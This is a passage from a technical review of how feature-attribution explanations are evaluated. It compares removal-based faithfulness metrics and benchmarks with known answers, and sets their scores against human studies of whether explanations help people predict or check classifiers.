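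One response is to look for a baseline that disrupts the model less. Saifullah and colleagues replaced a random 10% to 80% of the features with each candidate baseline and measured how much the model's performance dropped. They chose the baseline that caused the smallest drop, reasoning that every baseline removes information, and that any extra drop probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. For one of their models, this favoured an average image for the picture and, for the text, a special token that stood for hidden words during training.

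The procedure's weak point is its assumption that every baseline removes the information. A very light blur would do little damage because the picture would still be legible, so it would rank first without removing anything. The procedure works best when the candidate baselines clearly delete the feature, as hiding a word does.

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem by retraining the model. Their ROAR test uses the attribution method under evaluation to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with a fixed value, and trains a new model on the altered training images. The altered test images therefore resemble those the new model was trained on. If its accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the task requires.

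But the retrained model may use different features from the model being explained. Suppose a lender's data contains both monthly and annual income, and the original model uses only monthly income. A faithful explanation names monthly income. When ROAR removes that feature and retrains, the new model learns to use annual income and its accuracy doesn't change, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. ROAR measures whether the remaining data contains enough information to do the task, which is useful to know but doesn't show which features the original model used.

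The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a method's heatmaps outline the animal in each photograph, blanking out the highlighted pixels leaves cat-shaped and dog-shaped holes, and a retrained model can classify the images by those shapes. ROAD, one of the metrics in LATEC, avoids retraining and fills each removed pixel with a noisy mixture of its neighbours, which makes the hole harder to detect.

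Results from ROAR haven't always carried over to other metrics. Using ROAR, Hooker and colleagues found that averaging attributions over noisy copies of the input could improve their quality. Klein and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own metrics and found no substantial gain in faithfulness or robustness, though one of the two averaging techniques made the heatmaps less complex.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024), Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff found that the winning attribution method in a removal test could change with what replaced the removed pixels, or with whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. They propose running the test in both orders and subtracting one result from the other. Any damage from the replacement method that is unrelated to the explanation should affect both runs and largely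 cancel out. The rankings from this combined score were consistent across 40 replacement methods.

The four-feature model shows what subtraction can and can't fix. The table gives the average fall in the model's score as features are switched off one after another, calculated the same way as for AOPC earlier. The last column is the first minus the second.

| Explanation | Most important first (higher is better) | Least important first (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
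|---|---|---|---|
| AB | **13.2** | 12.0 | **1.2** |
| BC | 11.6 | **10.8** | 0.8 |
| CD | 12.2 | 11.4 | 0.8 |

The AB explanation is the best of the three in one direction and the worst in the other. This conflict comes entirely from interactions between the features. It can't be a replacement artefact, because the table of scores defines exactly what the model outputs when a feature is off. Subtracting produces a single winner, but a tester who cares only whether the top features are enough by themselves would still be right to choose BC.

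Removal artefacts therefore cause some of the disagreement, and better ways of removing features can reduce them, but even a perfect method would leave some disagreement.

### Whether a metric can pick the better explanation

Agreement between metrics doesn't show that they are right, as the complexity scores on images suggest. A more direct test gives a metric two explanations, one known to be better, and checks which gets the better score. Chan and colleagues call a metric's success rate on this test its diagnosticity:

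diagnosticity of F = P( F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v )

A metric that assigned scores at random would have a diagnosticity of 50%, and a perfect one would have 100%. Measuring diagnosticity requires pairs in which u is known to be more faithful, but such pairs are hard to obtain because researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this paradox. They let u be the output of an attribution method such as LIME or integrated gradients, and let v be a list of random numbers. Because the random numbers have no connection to the model, u is very likely to be more faithful.

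They tested six metrics on film reviews and news articles with two classifiers, the transformer BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN). Each combination of dataset and classifier had 8,000 pairs. The table gives the averages over three datasets and how many times the tester has to run the model for each explanation.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
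| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (as a correlation) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance and output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best and need few model runs. Even so, about one time in four, these metrics rated the output of a real attribution method no better than random numbers. This test was supposed to be easy, whereas in practice researchers use the metrics to choose between two real methods, which presumably differ by much less.

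The result in the last row is poor mostly because of ties. That metric gives only 0 or 1, and removing one word rarely changes the class, so most pairs of explanations tie, which counts as a failure to identify the better one. The metric is therefore nearly useless for comparing two explanations, but it doesn't usually give the random one the better score.

The more often the random list was in fact the better explanation, the less these percentages can be trusted. If that happens with a probability of at most ε, the measured diagnosticity can differ from the true value by at most ε. This is because the metric succeeds at its true rate on the fraction 1 − ε of pairs where u really is better, while its success rate on the remaining fraction ε could be anything from 0 to 1. With an ε of 5%, the comprehensiveness figure for BERT could be off by up to 5 percentage points in either direction.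 An error of that size is far too small to explain the gap between the first and last rows, but it might explain the 3-point gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Chan and colleagues presume that ε is small but cannot measure it.

The choice of "better" explanations may also favour some metrics. Some of these explanations came from word omission, which, like comprehensiveness, measures how much the model's score falls after a deletion. A metric based on another idea of faithfulness would have less in common with the explanations it was tested on.

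### Tests that need no correct explanation

MetaQuantus, which Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests metrics without needing a known answer. It makes tiny changes to the input or the model's parameters, which should barely affect a metric's scores, and then disruptive ones, which should affect them a lot. A metric whose scores vary widely after tiny changes is unreliable, whatever it measures. But a metric could be stable and responsive enough to pass both tests without measuring faithfulness.

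Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, test attribution methods by checking relations that should hold between an explanation and a model. For instance, changing a feature with a high attribution should affect the output more than changing one with a low attribution by the same amount. They trained many models on house prices and wine quality, kept the most accurate ones, and explained them with SHAP and LIME. On house prices, the rank correlation between attributions and actual effects was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. On wine quality, it was about 0.3 for both. Random attributions gave about 0, so the explanations contained some information about the models in every case.

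Their results also show that a perfect score can be uninformative. One check tests whether pairs of models whose explanations name different top features also differ accordingly in their behaviour. On the wine data, LIME scored a perfect 1.00 on a version of this check that counts every pair of models, but it had named the same top feature for practically every pair, so there was almost nothing to test.

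Such checks still assume a definition. In the four-feature model, an explanation could rank C above A because removing C and D together has a large effect. That ranking would break the first rule, since removing A alone has a larger effect than removing C alone. Spieker and colleagues accept that interactions can cause violations, and they treat a violation as a reason to look more closely rather than as proof that the explanation is wrong.

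### Models with known mechanisms

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2025), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover trained decision trees, which are simple enough to inspect, on 52,000 synthetic images in each of two experiments. They derived explanations from the trees that they considered perfectly faithful, then checked whether existing metrics gave these explanations a perfect score. None did, and the best metric was about 30% off. They concluded that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

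Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small neural networks by hand, each with one known behaviour. In one, a yes-or-no feature determines which weight the model applies to a number, as when a credit model treats salary differently for young and old applicants. In another, one feature cancels the effect of a second. In their medical example, a normal temperature suggests a low risk unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.

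The package mainly tests attribution methods, but researchers could also use its correct answers to test metrics. All the methods had errors close to zero on a plain weighted sum. On the model with cancelling features, the average squared error ranged from 0.06 for a method that samples Shapley values to 0.47 for KernelSHAP, although both are meant to estimate the same values. This case could reasonably serve as a test for metrics, because a metric should score the sampling method's explanation above KernelSHAP's.

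Such tests can also find ordinary mistakes. One classifier in the package has some features that add the same amount to the raw score of every class, so they don't affect the final probabilities. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's internal activity for an input with its activity for a baseline input, should have ignored these features but didn't. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error from 62.9 to zero. A researcher comparing methods on real data might have concluded that DeepLIFT itself was unfaithful.

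### What a planted explanation assumes

Even when a model's rules are known, researchers have to choose how to turn them into one number per feature. Lee and colleagues calculated their correct attributions by resetting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. This is one of several possible definitions of an attribution, so a metric that tests a different one could fail on their benchmark without being defective.

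Benchmark designers could disagree about the correct attributions for the earlier model, which outputs 1 only if an applicant has both a job and a guarantor. One might choose (1, 1), because removing either feature lowers the output by 1, while another might choose the Shapley values, (½, ½).

| Attributions | Infidelity, one feature removed at a time | Gap between the sum and the output |
|---|---|---|
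| (1, 1) | **0** | 1 |
| (½, ½) | 0.25 | **0** |

Lower is better in both columns. The first designer would conclude that infidelity identifies the true explanation and completeness doesn't. The second would conclude the reverse, although both designers know everything about the model.

Decision trees have this problem too. Suppose a tree splits first on an applicant's region and then on income, and this applicant would be refused in every region. A designer who copies the tree's path would include region in the correct explanation, but a removal metric would detect no effect from changing it. When a metric gives a "perfect" explanation an imperfect score, the cause may be a flaw in the metric or a mismatch of this kind. The 30% error in the decision tree experiments is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of it comes from each.

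In their benchmark, Lee and colleagues list the correct attributions as unavailable for networks that implement an arbitrary logical formula, even though they wrote the formula. Their package uses infidelity as the default score for those networks, which is the kind of metric that a benchmark with known answers was supposed to check.

The objection is weaker where the definitions agree. If the lender's formula gives shoe size a weight of zero, then an explanation that attributes the whole refusal to shoe size is wrong under any definition, and a metric that scores it above an accurate explanation is broken. The random attributions in the diagnosticity test are nearly as clear a case. The objection is also weak for additive models with a stated baseline, because they have no interactions. But whether a feature is irrelevant can depend on which output is being explained. The features that confused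 DeepLIFT raise the raw score of each class, so they belong in an explanation of that score but not in an explanation of the probability.

Tests on clear cases are good for rejecting metrics. The yes-or-no version of monotonicity and the test that removes only the top word both fail for uncontroversial reasons. Choosing among the metrics that pass depends on what the explanation is meant to show, so a benchmark helps only if its planted answers show the same thing.

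None of these experiments tested whether explanations with better scores benefit people more. Infidelity can always distinguish the loan attributions (−40, −30, −50) from (−40, −30, −45), and a test made of such pairs could give it a diagnosticity of 100%. But an applicant would probably read both lists the same way and make the same decision. Lee and colleagues say that judging explanations from a human point of view may require user studies, which they leave outside their benchmark. To find out whether a metric tracks the benefit to users, researchers would have to give people explanations with different scores and measure how well they perform a task.

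## Human studies that measured both metric scores and task performance

Researchers rarely measure both explanations' metric scores and how well people perform a task with them. Most papers include no user study. The share that did was about 20% in the review by Nauta and colleagues and 11% in *Position*.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a far lower share in a broader count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched a large database and found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people. That share is probably too low, because the list of phrases didn't include "user study" and nobody checked the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues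 reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. Some of the 128 studies only asked people whether they found the method explainable.

Studies that also computed metric scores are even rarer, and they compare those scores with task performance in two ways. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes ranking attribution methods by how much they improve users' accuracy, then checking which metric gives a similar ranking. Someone choosing a method needs this comparison. Other researchers correlate scores with performance across individual explanations, which is what someone needs when deciding whether to trust a particular heatmap.

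### Heatmaps that agree with human-drawn boxes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people and 11 machine-learning experts to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Participants saw the photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score. Most also saw one kind of explanation:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
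- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence high
- a heatmap of the most eye-catching object, from a separate program that doesn't use the classifier at all
- "nearest neighbours", the three training images with the same label that were most similar to the photograph in the classifier's internal representation

One run of the experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 mostly familiar categories, and another used photographs of 120 dog breeds. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third contained small alterations that made the classifier fail. The table gives the lay participants' average accuracy.

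| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and object heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of heatmap, even though one contained no information about the classifier. People shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the object heatmap. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people shown Extremal Perturbation or nearest neighbours did significantly worse than those shown only the confidence score. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group's average on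 the dog task.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered photographs in their normal proportions, where the classifier is usually right. On dogs, nearest neighbours gave the best accuracy, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a computer that accepted labels above a confidence threshold. People with heatmaps still did worse than the computer on dogs. On ImageNet, people with heatmaps did better than the computer, reaching up to 88.8% against its 80.8%, but people with only the confidence score also did better than the computer, at 84.8%.

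Among the experts, the six who saw nearest neighbours averaged 76.7% and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. No expert worked without an explanation, so the comparison can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hindered them.

The researchers then correlated lay participants' accuracy with three automatic scores. Each score compares a heatmap with a box a person drew around the object in the photograph. Intersection over union is the area shared by the box and the highlighted region, divided by the total area they cover. A heatmap passes weakly supervised localisation if a box fitted to its highlighted region has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the human-drawn box. It passes the pointing game if its brightest point falls inside the human-drawn box.

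For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with people's accuracy were 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.15 for localisation and 0.21 for the pointing game. A correlation of 0.22 means the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dog images, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07.

This result is a reason to distrust plausibility scores, though Nguyen and colleagues present it as a weakness of automatic evaluation. The study did not test faithfulness metrics. Agreement with a human's box measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a network may use different features from the ones people would use, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out.

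The correlations also cover only 150 photographs from each collection, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly, so being accurate just meant accepting its label. The correlations therefore don't measure whether well-placed heatmaps help people catch mistakes, which is probably more important for anyone supervising a classifier.

### Predicting a classifier after the explanations are gone

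Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested faithfulness metrics in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They collected data from 1,150 people across three experiments with different images, and analysed the data from the 723 who passed their checks. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heatmaps. Each participant completed this cycle three times.

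Hiding the explanations during the test prevented shortcuts like adding up the loan attributions. Participants could still look back at the five examples, so the test didn't depend much on memory. One group never saw explanations. Another saw maps of visually striking areas, made without using the classifier, in case any extra picture made people pay more attention.

The researchers call the benefit of an explanation its Utility:

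Utility-K = P( a person who studied K examples with explanations predicts f(x) ) / P( a person who studied them without explanations predicts f(x) )

Here f(x) is the classifier's output, whether or not it is correct. The overall Utility is the area under the curve of Utility-K against K, and the published figures match a simple average over the three sessions. A value of 1 means the explanations gave no benefit. In the first experiment, people who studied Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for those without explanations. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average to a Utility of 1.34.

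That experiment used huskies and wolves. The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias. The second used leaves from two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. For the huskies and foxes, the researchers showed equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so knowing the animals gave no advantage. Bold type marks a significant improvement over having no explanation.

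| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

No method scored above 1.00 on the foxes. The order of the methods also changed between the two experiments where explanations helped. The plain gradient tied for last on huskies and for first on leaves. Excluding the unrelated map, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.13. A metric that ranked the six methods the same way on both sets of images could not have matched people's results on both.

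Colin and colleagues suggest that the methods suit features of different sizes. Grad-CAM and occlusion produce coarse heatmaps, which work well for a snowy background but blur the veins and edges of a leaf. The plain gradient picks out fine detail but shows a large patch of snow as scattered specks.

"What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand" measured faithfulness as 1 minus the deletion score, so that higher is better, and plotted it against Utility for every method in all three experiments. The paper describes the relation as "weak, if maybe anti-correlated". In the husky and leaf experiments, the least useful methods were among those with the best deletion scores. Insertion and μFidelity, which is based on the faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues, predicted Utility no better. The faithfulness scores also showed no pattern that could explain why the methods failed in the fox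 experiment.

In their introduction, the researchers include complexity among the scores that appear to predict failures better than faithfulness does, but in the discussion they write that its correlation with Utility is too low to explain the failures. Both can be true, because one claim compares methods within an experiment and the other compares experiments. They measured complexity by the compressed size of the heatmap. On huskies, simpler heatmaps were associated with much higher Utility, while the results on leaves were inconclusive. Heatmaps of foxes were not noticeably more complex than the others, so complexity can't explain why every method failed on them.

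Complexity scores might therefore help someone choose a method for a task where heatmaps already help, but this is uncertain because the evidence comes from only six methods and one classifier. Grad-CAM's smooth maps compress well and also suit a classifier that relies on large areas of background, so either property could explain the result on huskies.

### A text study in which the scores did predict performance

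The best evidence in favour of automatic metrics comes from an older study, Dong Nguyen's *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (2018). Nguyen showed crowdworkers film reviews and posts from Christianity and atheism newsgroups. Each text had 10 or 20 highlighted words that an explanation method had ranked as most important for a neural network's prediction. For each explanation, five workers guessed the network's output, for a total of 8,100 guesses on reviews and 7,200 on posts.

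AOPC scores largely matched the workers' results when whole methods were compared. AOPC was calculated here by removing the top ten words, one after another.

| Explanation | AOPC, films | Workers' accuracy, films | AOPC, newsgroups | Workers' accuracy, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.008 | 52.2% | 0.011 | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.213 | 79.8% | 0.128 | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.243 | 85.1% | 0.139 | 76.1% |
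| Word omission | 0.244 | 86.8% | 0.142 | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 0.244 | 85.1% | 0.142 | 79.0% |

Random words rank last on both measures, and the quick version of LIME ranks next to last. The other three methods have nearly equal AOPC scores, and workers' accuracy with them differs by less than two points on films and about five on newsgroups.

The relation was weaker across individual explanations. The next table gives the rank correlation between an explanation's AOPC and the share of workers who guessed correctly, separated by whether the network was right.

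| Network's prediction | Films | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, positive class | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Correct, negative class | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Wrong, positive class | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Wrong, negative class | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The correlations were higher when the network was wrong. When it was right, a worker could ignore the highlights and still guess its prediction by reading the text. A worker could only guess a wrong prediction by noticing that the highlighted words pointed to the other class. The share of words that must be removed before the predicted class changes gave similar but mostly weaker results. Dong Nguyen calls the correlations moderate. Most are weaker than that, but those in the last row are clearly higher than any in the study with human-drawn boxes.

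The network's confidence probably hides part of the relation between AOPC and workers' accuracy. When the network is very sure of a review, deleting ten words barely changes its output, so the explanation gets a low AOPC however good it is. Such reviews also tend to be easy for people, so high confidence lowers AOPC while raising accuracy, which reduces the correlation. In a regression on the film reviews that controlled for confidence and for whether the network was right, a rise of 0.1 in AOPC went with a rise of about 5 percentage points in workers' accuracy.

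The variables in that regression together explained only 13% of the variation. The data also included the random explanations and used each review ten times, so the evidence is less precise than the 1,620 data points suggest. In a separate test that replaced some of the highlighted words at random, AOPC and workers' accuracy fell together.

### Two comparisons that include guided backpropagation

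Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, gave people and a model the same masked photographs of happy or angry faces. The masks hid everything except the pixels that a method ranked highest, increasing from 5% to 60% of the image. The 62 participants said which emotion they saw, or that they weren't sure. They consistently did best with guided backpropagation, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and the plain gradient. The model's performance on the masked photographs, a test similar to sufficiency, did not rank the methods consistently, and the plain gradient sometimes came first.

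The title says the two kinds of metric are not correlated, but the paper compares rankings of three methods and reports no correlation coefficient. The participants also had the unusual task of recognising an emotion without seeing or predicting the model's answer. Guided backpropagation mostly marks edges, so its masks probably left something like a line drawing of a face. People may have done well because the drawing was legible, whether or not the model used those edges. Subhash and colleagues describe guided backpropagation's heatmaps as clean but unfaithful.

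*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) reports the same finding in nearly the same words. It is probably an earlier account of the same work, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

A different method did best in a more recent study, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map* (2025). Kares, Speith and colleagues recruited 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each saw heatmaps from one of Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME and estimated, among other things, how accurate an image classifier was. Grad-CAM improved participants' abilities most, while guided backpropagation scored best on metrics for faithfulness, robustness, complexity and agreement with human-drawn boxes. The groups didn't differ in trust or satisfaction. Some metrics were associated with how well participants understood the classifier, but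 often in a counterintuitive way.

Kares and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on whether metrics can replace user studies. Their own prediction was no better than the metrics. Before collecting data, they expected guided backpropagation to do best with users because they believed that people prefer edges to surfaces.

### How a study could miss a real relation

These studies do not prove that faithfulness metrics are unrelated to usefulness, because a study can find a weak correlation for several reasons even when a stronger relation exists.

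These studies are limited by how few methods they compared. With three methods, two unrelated rankings would still agree on the best one a third of the time, and two imperfect measures of the same quality would often disagree. It is therefore weak evidence by itself that one ranking put Grad-CAM first and the other put guided backpropagation first. Six methods are also few, since an observed correlation of zero across six data points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. Colin and colleagues have 18 points across their three experiments, but they tested the same six methods each time, and in one experiment none of the methods helped participants.

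A narrow range of scores also weakens correlations. In Dong Nguyen's newsgroup data, the correlation between the five methods' average AOPC and workers' accuracy is 0.97, but it drops to about 0.54 without the random explanations. In the film data it stays at 0.97 without them, mostly because the quick version of LIME is clearly worse than the rest. A metric can be good at detecting terrible explanations but poor at distinguishing between decent ones, which is what most comparisons of published attribution methods require.

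In the study with human-drawn boxes, the measured accuracy for each photograph was noisy because only about two people judged it with a given kind of heatmap. The result was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. With Grad-CAM, people accepted the correct ImageNet labels 89% of the time on average. If the true rates for individual photographs had that same average and a standard deviation of 15 points, chance would produce more than 60% of the variation in measured accuracy, and a true correlation of 0.36 would appear as 0.22.

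In the leaf experiment, about 30 people gave 21 answers each for every method. The standard error of a method's Utility is therefore at least 0.02, and the top five methods differ by only 0.03. A repeat of the experiment might rank these five differently, so a metric cannot be expected to reproduce their order.

Averaging over images can also hide a relation between scores and performance. A method's mean deletion score combines images where its heatmap is accurate with images where it isn't, and people's performance may depend on which images they studied. But for the film reviews, the relation was obvious in the averages, and differences in the network's confidence obscured it among individual explanations.

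These problems make it harder to tell whether scores and usefulness are related, but the results are still evidence against the stronger assumption that a better score guarantees a more useful explanation. On the foxes, heatmaps with ordinary faithfulness scores gave people no measurable help, and on huskies and leaves some of the best-scoring methods were the least useful. Colin and colleagues tested only three faithfulness metrics. Other metrics rank explanations differently, so one of them might have matched usefulness better, but a researcher who tried twenty metrics on six methods would probably find a good match by chance.

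I think the evidence gives some reason to trust AOPC as a filter for bad explanations of short lists of words, but none of the image studies supports using a faithfulness score to pick the most helpful heatmap. I would read the evidence the same way if the correlations were a little higher.

### Why an accurate heatmap might not help

If the weak relation is real, it could have at least three causes. People may be unable to read the explanation, the explanation may add nothing they need, or it may make them trust the AI too much.

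The data on dogs show the third most clearly. The table gives how often people accepted the classifier's label for unaltered photographs.

| Shown with the label | Accepted when the label was right | Accepted when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Confidence and object heatmap | 71.2% | 53.8% |
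| Confidence and nearest neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% |

With Extremal Perturbation, people accepted correct labels 4 percentage points more often and incorrect labels 9 points more often. They became more willing to agree and worse at distinguishing correct labels from incorrect ones. Nguyen and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations in text tasks also made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

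Over-reliance can look like a benefit if the AI is usually right. Compared with showing the confidence score alone, showing nearest neighbours raised accuracy by 4.4 points when the AI's label was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the label was wrong. If those rates held for all photographs, nearest neighbours would raise overall accuracy whenever the classifier was right more than about 66% of the time. The classifier is right on about 77% of ordinary dog photographs, which helps explain why nearest neighbours did badly in the experiment's mixture but well in the estimate for normal proportions.

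Over-reliance doesn't explain all of these results. On ImageNet, the heatmaps changed the overall acceptance rate by no more than 2 points. In the fox and masked-face experiments, participants never saw the classifier's answer during the test, so they had no advice to rely on.

For the foxes, Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that heatmaps don't add the information people need. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not which feature of that part mattered. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, even someone who reads it perfectly may have to guess whether the classifier is responding to pointed ears or broad ones. For the huskies, location was enough, because seeing that the highlighted area was snow revealed the rule.

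To test this, they used a computed measure of how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look to people. Over all 18 combinations of method and experiment, its correlation with Utility comes to about −0.75, so explanations helped less when the regions looked alike. This is much stronger than their result for faithfulness, but much of it comes from differences between the three experiments, which also differed in the classifier, the images and the difficulty of the task.

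The researchers suggest that attributions may stop being useful above some threshold of similarity, but their figures don't support a fixed one. Integrated gradients scored 0.411 for similarity on leaves, higher than any method scored on the foxes, and still helped people significantly. Fifteen examples may also have been too few for anyone to learn a subtle difference between foxes, even with a good explanation.

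It is harder to tell whether an explanation lacks information or people have trouble reading the information it contains. One newsgroup post came from the atheism group, but the network confidently assigned it to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "seminary". The explanation had good deletion scores and was probably faithful. Workers read the post, saw that it was about atheism and guessed wrong. They may have overlooked the highlights, or noticed them but had no way of knowing which group the network associated with "mail".

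Dong Nguyen suggests also showing the words that count against the prediction, or how often each word occurs in the two groups. Showing the words that count against the prediction could give away the answer if the display marks which words count for it. The frequencies would supply the missing information without naming the answer. An experiment could give some participants the frequencies and others only practice in reading the highlights. If the frequencies helped and the practice didn't, the highlights lacked information. If practice alone was enough, participants had been unable to use information that was already in the highlights.

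## Human experiments that vary one property at a time

An experiment that varies one property changes one thing about the explanation and keeps everything else the same. Most user studies of attributions instead compare named methods, such as LIME and SHAP, which differ in many ways at once. Suppose loan officers predict a model's decisions better with LIME than with SHAP. LIME may have been more faithful, or it may have listed three features where SHAP listed thirty. The study would show which method worked better but not why, so it would be little help to someone with a different model or task. Nofshin and colleagues cite two studies of counterfactual simulation, one of which found LIME best and the other a method called Prototype.

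Researchers usually have to write explanations by hand or generate them to specification to vary a single property, as Nofshin and colleagues did for a study with invented alien patients. These explanations are artificial, but the researchers know exactly how the explanations differ.

### Length, new concepts and repetition

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested what makes if-then rules hard to use. Participants saw rules that supposedly described how a machine-learning system chose meals for an alien, based on facts such as the weather and the alien's mood. Participants had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so they had to rely on the rules. Another version used medicines instead of meals.

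Each participant did three tasks. In simulation, they picked a meal that the rules would recommend. In verification, they checked whether a given meal fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether the alien's satisfaction with a meal would change if one of the facts changed.

There were three experiments for each version:

- **Length:** the rules had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 items in each line's output.
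- **New concepts:** the rules used 1, 3 or 5 concepts, which were either named and defined on lines of their own or written out in full each time.
- **Repetition:** each input condition appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed data from 367. Most of the others were excluded because they failed the practice questions. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on response time and on how difficult participants found the explanation, rated from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Each cell gives the result for the medicine version first, then the meal version.

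| Change to the rules | Extra seconds | Change in difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 / 1.0 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| One more item in each output | 2.4 / 1.6 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| One more concept | 6.0 / 5.9 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| One more repetition | 1.9 / 0.9 | 0.06 / 0.07 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 / −7.9 | −0.23 / −0.12 |

New concepts slowed people down most. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from 2 lines to 10 added 8 or 9 seconds. Repetition had no statistically significant effect on time in either version, and length had a significant effect in only one. (Lage and colleagues write that this was the meal version, but their reported p-values match the medicine version.) The difficulty ratings mostly followed the times, though Lage and colleagues note that people who worked faster also earned more per hour.

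None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, so people who found a question hard could take longer over it. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy was much lower. Changes that only slowed these participants down might therefore lead a loan officer with two minutes per application to make more mistakes. The practice questions had also screened out many of the people most likely to struggle.

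Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. But the same kinds of complexity made all three tasks harder, which gives some support to the idea of a general measure of complexity.

Named concepts made rules harder to use, which surprised the researchers. For example, a lender's rules might define "settled" as having at least five years in the job and no missed payments, and then approve anyone who is settled and earns over 40 thousand. The name shortens the approval rule, but the reader has to find the definition before applying it. If the rule spelled out both conditions instead, it would be longer, but the reader could check it in one place.

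Even this experiment didn't completely isolate the number of concepts. Each named concept added a line, and participants needed every concept to reach the answer, whereas in the length experiment they could skip irrelevant lines. Part of the 6 seconds is therefore probably time spent on another step of reasoning.

### What the complexity formulas count

The number of non-zero attributions is roughly equivalent to the number of lines. By these estimates, a new concept adds as much time as five or six lines, but "income" and an unfamiliar "financial resilience index" each add one to the count. Lage and colleagues didn't vary how unequal the items were, so their results are no evidence that entropy or the Gini index tracks effort.

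Narayanan and colleagues' scheme for if-then rules counts every property tested here, but adding up the counts would be a mistake because a repeated term adds much less difficulty than a new concept. Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers who design rules with little overlap should worry more about length and new concepts. It is unknown whether these properties add the same difficulty to a bar chart of attributions.

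### One model shown in different ways

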